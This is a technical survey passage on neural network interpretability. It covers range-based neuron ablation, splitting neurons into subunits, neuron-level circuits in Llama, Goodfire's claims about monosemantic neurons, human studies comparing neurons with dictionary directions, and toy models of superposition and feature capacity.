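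No test on portraits would reveal this error. If the auditor leaves the neuron on instead, the label causes a different mistake: seeing the "lipstick" neuron respond to pictures from a wildlife camera, the auditor may conclude that the classifier is relying on something irrelevant when it is recognising a boar. Looking at pictures from across the neuron's whole range of outputs would have shown the auditor that it also responds to boars, provided that the dataset contained any.

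### Reading a neuron by its range of outputs

In this example, the auditor could keep the neuron and label its outputs instead, with 8 to 10 for lipstick and 5 to 7 for boars. Haider and colleagues propose a method of this kind, called NeuronLens. For each concept, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's outputs on examples of that concept. The concept's range is then

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

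which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve. To remove the concept, they set the unit to zero only when its output falls inside the range.

The table compares this with switching units off completely. It gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on DBpedia and on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories.

| Model and dataset | Units off: target class | Units off: other classes | Range only: target class | Range only: other classes |
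|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBpedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The range method removes the target about as well as switching units off, and does less damage to other classes and to Llama's general ability to predict text. Switching off the units for AG News classes raised Llama's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, from 7.0 to 12.8, while the range method raised it only to 8.0. Even so, Llama lost about half to two-thirds of its accuracy on the classes the intervention was supposed to spare.

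Overlapping ranges are a likely reason. If a unit's outputs for two concepts have the same spread and their means are 2σ apart, about 69% of the outputs for the second concept fall inside the first concept's range. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are more than 5σ apart. Haider and colleagues report that the outputs for each concept follow something close to a bell curve, but that shape doesn't determine how far apart the curves are. They found substantial overlap in GPT-2's early layers and better separation from about the fifth or sixth layer on.

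The method also needs labelled examples of every concept, so it can't assign a range to a meaning nobody has thought of. Some neurons give the same output for different features. The neuron described earlier outputs 1 for either whiskers or a grille, so no choice of ranges could distinguish the two.

### Splitting a neuron into several units

Whiskers and a grille produce the same output from that neuron, but through different inputs from the layer below. Dreyer and colleagues therefore divide a neuron into "virtual" neurons. They cluster the images that activate it most strongly by which lower-layer neurons contributed to the response, then assign each new picture to the nearest cluster. This gives the auditor a better label for each response, but the auditor still can't switch off a single meaning, because the network itself still has only one neuron.

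Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, build the division into the network's weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the image regions that activate a unit most strongly.
2. For each region, multiply every input to the unit by its weight, and cluster the resulting lists. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Create one subunit for each cluster. If an input contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. A group of clusters can also share a weight, and if there is no clear winner, all the subunits get equal parts.
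4. Add the subunits' outputs together to recover the original unit's total.

With the whisker-and-grille neuron, DUNE would give one subunit the whisker weight of 2, the other the grille weight of 2, and each half the bias, −0.5. A picture with whiskers gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the first subunit and −0.5 in the second, which add up to 1, the same as before. A picture with a grille gives −0.5 and 1.5, which also add up to 1, but the separate values now distinguish the two cases. An auditor could change the whisker subunit without changing the grille subunit.

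The network's output stays the same because the subunits' weights and biases add up to the originals. Any division of the weights, even a random one, would do this, so it is no evidence that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues tested whether they are meaningful on DINOv2. On a measure of how similar a unit's top-activating examples are, the original units scored 36.2, the subunits 64.9 and the best SAE 56.9. A second test gave each unit a one-concept description and measured how well it predicted the unit's output across the full image set, not just the top-activating examples. The original units scored 10.5, the subunits 34.1 and the best SAE 33.0, so DUNE's lead over SAEs on this test was small.

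DUNE's clearer advantage is that it preserves the model's accuracy. DINOv2's classification accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, while the SAE with the best score for similar examples reduced it to 82.9%. Another SAE came within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the original accuracy, but its units were less coherent than the ones it replaced.

Bağcı and colleagues also tried to remove one object from a model's captions without disturbing the rest. They asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained a cake. They then found the subunits that pushed it most towards "yes" and set them to negative values. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other objects than when the researchers changed the original units or SAE features. This is direct evidence that splitting units can reduce an intervention's side effects.

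So far, DUNE works only on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time. The DINOv2 layer in the main test turns 3,072 inputs into 768 outputs, so its units are probably the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, not its neurons. DUNE also splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units can duplicate one another. Most subunits are active on most inputs, often with negative values, which makes them harder to interpret than the mostly zero entries of an SAE.

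DUNE also starts from the strongest responses in a chosen dataset, so it has two of the same problems as labels. A feature that never appears among those responses gets no subunit, and its weights end up in the subunits for other features.

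## Tests of whether neurons can still serve as units of explanation

Splitting neurons or replacing them with an SAE's dictionary takes extra work, and researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced some of a language model's behavior to small sets of its own neurons. Goodfire, a startup, went further and claimed that most neurons in large language models have one main job. But in experiments on image classifiers, volunteers found it easier to recognise what a dictionary direction responds to than what a neuron responds to.

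### Tracing a behavior to a few neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behavior. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta whose MLPs have about 459,000 neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They paired each sentence with one that called for the other form of the verb. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

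They chose the neurons in four steps:

1. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Subtract the logit of the wrong verb from the logit of the right one, and call the difference m.
2. Record how much each neuron's output v differs between the two sentences of a pair. This is Δv.
3. Estimate how much m would change for each unit of change in the neuron's output. This is the gradient, ∂m/∂v. The neuron's attribution is Δv × ∂m/∂v.
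4. Keep the neurons with the highest attributions, averaged over the pairs.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each unit of output adds 0.2 to m. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

The third step is difficult because the gradient can change as the neuron's output changes. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two outputs. Arora and colleagues used ten points, but got better results with RelP, which calculates the gradient once, on a simplified version of the model. RelP freezes the parts that make the model non-linear, such as the attention weights, at the values they have for that sentence. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

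Arora and colleagues then tested the chosen neurons in the original model. They replaced the output of every other neuron with its average over the dataset and measured how much of m survived:

faithfulness = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₂ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the result with only the circuit working normally, m₂ is the result for the whole model, and m₀ is the result with every neuron set to its average. If m₁ is 3.6, m₂ is 4 and m₀ is 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A reverse test set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left everything else alone. If the behavior disappears, nothing important is missing from the circuit.

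With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, and about as few units as a circuit of SAE features needs. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits under integrated gradients, but about the same size under RelP. Neurons are also exact, whereas an SAE reconstructs a layer's activity imperfectly and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

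The comparison covers one public set of SAEs for Llama, with further results for two Gemma models, and it tests subject-verb agreement, which is a simple task. Switching neurons off by setting them to their average outputs probably also helps to keep the circuits small. The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to supply only what varies. The circuits also have far more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

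### A neuron for saying the capital

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to its capital, Austin. Without paired sentences to compare, they multiplied each neuron's whole output by the gradient and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers.

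For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read automatically written descriptions of them and picked 23 that seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, for capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. An earlier study had found the same groups in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. But Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce that study and chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the match is weaker evidence than if the groups had emerged automatically.

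The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the outputs of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. The exception was the "state" group.

They then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. Its automatic description was the word "is" in text about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's output switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most cases. So a single neuron can have a large and predictable effect, at least on questions like these.

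Other neurons in the Dallas circuit fit their groups less well. One in the "say Austin" group had the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston. These neurons help produce "Austin" on this prompt, but a label based on this prompt would misdescribe what they do on others.

### Why a small circuit does not show that its neurons have one meaning

A circuit is sparse if only a few neurons contribute much to the model's answer to a prompt, and this is what Arora and colleagues measured. Sparsity doesn't establish that those neurons are monosemantic, which would require each one to contribute much only on related prompts. Their 50 questions were all about capitals, so they can't show whether a neuron also contributes to answers on unrelated topics.

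Circuits can be small and still share many of their neurons. Suppose a model of this size had 10,000 unrelated behaviors and each used 200 neurons. The circuits would contain 2 million neurons in total, counting repeats, so the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits. Each circuit would still use fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons.

Superposition also leads us to expect small circuits. Features that share a neuron in this way rarely occur together, so on any one prompt the neuron usually carries only one of its meanings. A researcher studying that prompt would find that the neuron had a clear role and would have no reason to suspect a second role. The results therefore show that neurons can be good units for explaining a particular answer, but not how many of those neurons are polysemantic.

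### Goodfire's claim that most neurons have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

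His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins training with one meaning and then gains others, each related to something it already detects. His example, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, is a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary. Under superposition, the features on a neuron needn't be related.

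Cammarata also describes a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", to web addresses encoded as strings of letters and digits, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. So even when a neuron's top-activating examples seem to have no vocabulary in common, the way the text is written may be hiding a connection.

Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its output in the opposite direction. These findings are better evidence than a new label for the old pictures, because the cat-and-car label would not predict them. But the V shape alone does not explain why Olah and colleagues' synthetic pictures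 for this neuron contained whiskers and furry legs, which a pure V detector would not need. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. On that reading, the V may explain why the two meanings share a neuron without fully describing what the neuron does.

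One way to test whether the neuron responds only to V shapes would be to show the network many kinds of V-shaped objects, along with pictures of cats and cars with no V visible. If only the V mattered, the neuron would respond about equally to all the V shapes and hardly at all to the other pictures.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as related. "Iy" is related to "diy", and "diy" is related to "do it yourself", but "iy" may not be related to "do it yourself" in a way that helps someone use the label. A neuron could grow by recursive generalization and still end up polysemantic by the ordinary definition. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

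### How to read Goodfire's numbers

Cammarata estimates from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These are the company's own estimates, and Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

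A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's output. In models like Qwen and Llama, an MLP neuron multiplies two signals, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own meaning. If poles are defined this way, a neuron that has unrelated meanings for its two signs counts as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the usual definition. The share of monosemantic neurons could therefore be well below 90%.

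"One main job" is also a weaker condition than "one meaning". Foote's GPT-2 neuron, which has one common behavior and one rare one, would probably meet the weaker condition. That would be good enough for many purposes, but an auditor who has to rule out side effects needs to know about the rare behavior. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that Nanda has a related worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that the picture is complete.

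The same article reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in 2023. With the help of modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points, so the standard for success is a more serious concern than chance in the choice of neurons. thezvi points out that the 1.7% and the 90% reported for Qwen are not directly comparable.

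Better tools could also find connections that aren't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes saw patterns in random sets of sentences, and they saw them for most random directions. An AI system with more knowledge and a longer search might find a link between almost any texts. To show that the links reflect what the neurons do, Goodfire would need to give the same labellers shuffled examples and random directions, without telling them which were which, and find that far fewer of those seemed to have one main job.

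A second Goodfire article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), comes closer to a test of this kind. The company claims that natural-language descriptions can predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron fires. The descriptions can be very specific. One neuron fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase is part of an argument about wealth inequality.

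The significance of 95% accuracy depends on the test texts. If a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, always predicting that it won't fire is right 99.9% of the time. If it fires on half the test tokens, that strategy is right only 50% of the time, and 95% is impressive. The inactive examples also need to resemble the active ones. For this neuron, they should include percent signs in ordinary statistics, because random text would be too easy to reject. Even perfect prediction would not establish that a neuron has a single meaning, since "fires on lipstick and on wild boars" could be an excellent description of a polysemantic neuron.

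Cammarata's broader claim, that networks learn by generalization and not by packing unrelated things together, also has to fit the evidence of superposition elsewhere in language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Liu, Liu and Gore, who examined the output layers of four families of models. These layers represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions, and the researchers found that every token had a direction and the directions overlapped. This is superposition of tokens in a space without neurons, so MLP neurons in the same models could still have one meaning each.

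### What people recognise in neurons and in dictionary directions

Colin and colleagues tested whether people can recognise what a neuron's examples have in common. They recruited 481 online participants, of whom 392 successfully completed one of three experiments. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting pictures, then chose which of two new pictures shared a visual pattern with the first nine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

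Colin and colleagues compared 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with directions in the activity of the same layers. To find a direction for each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated the neuron most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activity on those pictures. This technique does a similar job to an SAE, approximating the activity as a sum of ten directions in amounts that are never negative. They paired the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures. Each participant saw either only neurons or only directions.

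| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II, stricter contrast pictures | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| III, stricter contrast pictures | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second and third experiments addressed a flaw in the first by using contrasting pictures from the same or related categories. If a neuron's top pictures show fish and the contrasting ones show dogs, a participant can pick the new picture of a fish without noticing what the neuron detects. Colin and colleagues think the stricter contrasting pictures only partly solved this problem.

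If participants either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of 76.2% means that they knew it about 52% of the time, and 85.1% means about 70%. Dictionary directions are clearly easier to recognise, but people could often recognise the pattern in a neuron's pictures as well. The directions influenced the network's decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so their extra clarity did not come from choosing directions that have little effect on the network. In both networks, dictionary directions from later layers were easier to recognise, while neurons showed no reliable improvement with depth.

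The comparison favours dictionary directions, so the result is weaker evidence against neurons than it might seem. Each direction is the most common part of the layer's activity when its partner neuron was active, so it should look more uniform than the neuron. The other nine directions, which nobody was asked to recognise, contain whatever else the neuron responds to.

On the other hand, participants can do well on the task even when a neuron is polysemantic. If the nine pictures show five dogs and four cars, a participant who sees a new picture of a dog can match it to the five dogs and answer correctly. The pictures also came from the 150 that activated the neuron most, which can leave out a weaker second meaning. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that 76% of neurons are monosemantic. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since added a harder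 task, in which people predict where in a new picture a feature will fire.

Colin and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's dictionary directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, and first described this as greater superposition. In their journal abstract, they more cautiously call the representations "potentially more superposed". The caution is justified, because directions spread over many neurons are not necessarily in superposition.

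These findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, who asked how few units of a language model are enough to produce an answer. The image classifier study asked whether people can see a common pattern in the pictures that activate a unit.

### A test that could show single meanings

A good neuron to test first would be the one that Arora and colleagues used to switch answers from capitals to states. A researcher could collect text from many unrelated sources and sample it at every level of the neuron's output, positive and negative, including the weak responses that lists of top-activating examples leave out. One group of people would use half of this text to write a description of a single concept, without listing alternatives. Another group would use the description to predict the neuron's output on the other half, which should come from different sources.

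The researcher would then switch the neuron off while the model processed ordinary text and record where the model's predictions changed. If they changed only in passages about capitals, and the description also predicted the neuron's outputs much better than descriptions of random directions predicted theirs, that would be strong evidence that the neuron is monosemantic. The same result for a random sample of neurons would support Goodfire's view of the whole model. If the neuron also responded strongly to recipes, and the model predicted recipes worse without it, the neuron would be polysemantic, but the circuit for capitals would still be just as small.

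## Why training can put several features on one neuron

If a layer has fewer neurons than there are useful features, it can represent some features and leave out the rest, or it can represent several features on the same neurons, with some errors. Elhage and colleagues built a very small network, called the toy model of superposition, to find out when training leads to each result. They generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were.

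### The toy model

The network receives a list of features f, compresses it into a shorter list x, and tries to rebuild the original:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the smaller space. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of x with that feature's direction, adds a bias from the list b, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

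L = Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)².

Here Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which represents how much performance on a real task would drop if the network got that feature wrong. The other main setting is sparsity, S, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When a feature isn't zero, its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions behaved similarly. Without the final ReLU, however, the model represented only as many features as it had dimensions, no matter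 how rare the features were.

### Why sharing pays only for rare features

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the trade-off exactly for two features and one dimension, the case where it is easiest to see. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in opposite directions, so x = f₁ − f₂, and reads them back as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). This recovers both features exactly unless both are on. In that case x is 0, so both outputs are 0 and each feature has a squared error of 1. Both are on with probability p², so the average total squared error is 2p².

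The network could instead store only the first feature and always output 0 for the second. Its average error would then be p. If each feature is on 10% of the time, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with dropping a feature. At 60%, the errors are 0.72 and 0.6. The two errors are equal at p = ½, or at p = ⅓ if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of 0.

With the ReLU, errors occur only when both features are on. When only the first is on, the reading for the second is −1, and the ReLU turns this into 0. Without the ReLU, either feature alone would also cause an error. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are.

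### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon packs features more tightly, with five directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and directions two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but when one feature is active at a value of 1, its two neighbours still read 0.309 even if they are absent. A bias of −0.309 removes those readings as well.

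The table gives the readings before the bias, and the final outputs, for two inputs.

| Feature | Reading, only 1 on | Output | Reading, 1 and 3 on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is on, the model's output picks out the right feature, but the value is too low. Trained models compensate by making the directions longer. If the directions are about 20% longer and the bias is −0.447, the model outputs 1 for a feature at full strength, but still only 0.28 for one at half strength.

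When features 1 and 3 are on, their directions add up to a point exactly along feature 2's direction, so the model outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two that are present. If all five features are on equally, their directions cancel and x is the same as for an empty input, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues make the same point about three features in two dimensions.

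These mistakes matter more when features often occur together. If each of the five features is independently on 1% of the time, inputs with exactly one feature are about 49 times as common as inputs with two or more. At 10%, they are about four times as common. At 50%, inputs with two or more features outnumber inputs with exactly one by about five to one, so the pentagon would be a bad choice.

Which features occur together also matters. When neighbours 1 and 2 are both on, each reads 1.309, and the bias brings both down to exactly 1. The pentagon therefore handles that pair perfectly, though it fails on 1 and 3. Elhage and colleagues found that training arranged features accordingly, with those that never occurred together in opposite directions. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't. When space was very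 short, the model merged such a pair into one direction.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) extends these experiments to more realistic correlations. Its features are the most frequent words in a collection of text, apart from very common ones like "the", and each input records which of them appear in a passage. Shi and colleagues report that correlated features in these models sometimes help reconstruct one another, so overlap isn't always harmful. The features that overlap in a trained network are therefore unlikely to be random, and different networks trained on similar data may combine the same ones.

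### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

The pentagon is an example of superposition, but not yet of polysemantic neurons, because the two entries of x have no activation function and so don't form a privileged basis. Rotating all five directions together leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged.

In a layer of real neurons, superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle, because when there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must represent more than one feature. But the principle doesn't determine how many neurons will be polysemantic, or how many features each will represent.

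To study this, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wf)

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The entries of h are neurons, and each row of W shows which features feed into one neuron. The team gave the network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is active | Neurons serving one feature | Neurons serving several | Features represented |
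|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As the features get rarer, the network represents more of them and has fewer monosemantic neurons. In the second row, the three most important features each keep their own neuron, and the next three share two neurons. Each of these two neurons represents one feature when active alone, and both active together represent the third, so each neuron responds to two features. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron responds to four features.

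This network from Elhage and colleagues has an artificial weakness, in that the hidden ReLU doesn't help with its task. If the hidden layer had a bias, training would push all the neurons into the range where a ReLU has no effect, and they would behave like the linear bottleneck again.

The team therefore built another network, which had to output the absolute value of each feature. Features could now be negative, and computing |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f) required the hidden ReLUs. An exact computation takes two neurons per feature, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 features this way. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were highly mixed, and at 0.1%, all the neurons were highly mixed.

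Between these extremes, the same layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for other features, so a list of top-activating examples would show mostly the main feature.

Some neurons represented two features with unequal weights. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ to A and 2 to B. If B is −1, the neuron outputs 0.5, which correctly contributes 1 to B's output and adds only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which correctly contributes 1 to A's output but adds 4 to B's. A second neuron then suppresses B's output whenever A is on. This can protect the more important feature at the expense of the other.

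### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's dimensions as a budget that the features compete for. They call a feature's share of the budget its capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum covers every feature, including i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the model ignores has a capacity of 0. Two features of equal length in opposite directions each have a capacity of ½. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had already used the same quantity, calling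 it "dimensionality".

The best way to divide the limited capacity is to give each extra bit to whichever feature would reduce the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. For a very important feature, extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this all the way up to a capacity of 1, so the feature gets a whole dimension. For a very unimportant feature, even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less, so the feature gets none.

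Whether features share dimensions depends on whether each addition to a feature's capacity helps more or less than the one before. For rare features, the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second half, so it is better to spread capacity over many features. For common features, the second half reduces the loss more, so the best solution gives whole dimensions to a few features and nothing to the rest.

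Scherlis and colleagues derived an exact rule for a network that learns a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σ vᵢfᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. The weight vᵢ acts as the feature's importance. The rule also depends on the kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active with probability p, and its strength is then spread evenly on both sides of zero, k = 1.8/p. When k is above 3, the best capacity is

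Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] × vᵢ/t − 2/(k − 3),

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

For example, a network might have three dimensions for six features with importances 1.5, 0.84, 0.68, 0.52, 0.36 and 0.1, and k = 11, which means that each feature is active about 16% of the time. The threshold is then t = 1, and the capacities are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The most important feature gets a whole dimension, the next four share two dimensions, and the network drops the last. If the features were active more than 60% of the time, k would be below 3, and the top three features would get one dimension each and the others none.

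An important feature can still end up sharing dimensions with other features. When Scherlis and colleagues ran the model that Elhage and colleagues used, with six features in three dimensions, a feature could end up sharing even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen in Scherlis and colleagues' own model, so the exact thresholds from either model may not apply to a real network.

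We also can't infer from capacity alone how many features a neuron responds to, because rotating all the directions leaves every capacity unchanged. The number also depends on how features group together. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features tend to form small groups, such as opposite pairs, and the groups don't interfere with one another. With suitable axes, each neuron would mix only a few features. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so each neuron mixes many of them.

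### What the theory predicts about training

The theory predicts that widening a layer will reduce the number of polysemantic neurons, but only once the layer is wide enough. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow models, the features split into a group with directions of normal length and a group with lengths near zero, which the model had effectively dropped. As the width increased, the model represented more of the dropped features until it represented all 10,000.

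The model represented more features than it had dimensions at every width tested, and the number of features per dimension was highest around the width at which it first represented all of them. Up to that width, extra dimensions go mostly to features the model had left out. Beyond it, every feature is already represented, so extra dimensions give each one more room. Guo and colleagues estimate that the critical width grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. Raising E from 50 to 100 would then increase the critical width by about 74%. Nobody knows n or E for a real language model, so we can't use the theory to tell whether a given layer is above or below the critical width.

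Features also interfere with each other less in a wide layer than in the pentagon, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features can be as small as 0.03. If 50 other features are on at full strength and their effects are as likely to be positive as negative, the false signal in a reading is typically about 0.03 × √50 ≈ 0.2. With only five on, it is about 0.07.

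Adding neurons to a model normally increases the computation needed for each input. The increase is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each input. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect these models to have less superposition than ordinary ones with the same computing budget.

The effect of changing the training data depends on whether all features become rarer or only some. If every feature becomes rarer, collisions become less frequent and the theory predicts more sharing. If one feature becomes rarer than the rest, the network gains less from representing it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by changing how often one of the pentagon's five features was active. As it became rarer, the others moved closer to it, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the remaining four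 in opposite pairs. Adding more topics to a training set could therefore increase sharing by making many existing features rarer and giving the network new ones to represent, but it might also lead the network to drop some older features.

Elhage and colleagues argue that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers because the features there are rarer. A dog's floppy ear appears in far fewer pictures than a simple edge does, so features in later layers should be sparser. The pattern fits the theory, but other things also change with depth, including the number of features and what the network does with them.

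The training objective affects whether features share a dimension by setting how important each feature is. If a new objective makes one feature much more important than the others, that feature should get its own dimension. Scherlis and colleagues' model has six features in three dimensions. When five of the features are equally important and the sixth is 2.5 times as important as each of them, the sixth always gets its own dimension, no matter how rare the features are. An objective that makes all the features about equally important should lead to more sharing, provided the features are rare.

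These predictions also mean that the number of polysemantic neurons can fall either because the layer has gained enough room to separate its features or because it has stopped representing some of them. In the hidden-layer experiment, networks with only monosemantic neurons represented five features, while fully polysemantic ones represented up to ten. A study that reports fewer polysemantic neurons under a new training regime should therefore also check whether the network has lost any abilities.

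### What the theory leaves out

Capacity theory describes the best solution, which training may not find. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of their ten-feature network partly because small networks often ended up with worse arrangements. Their optimiser also had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another, so a model could get stuck with a pentagon when two opposite pairs would have had a lower loss. The theory also does not cover incidental polysemanticity or the spare copies of features that dropout may encourage.

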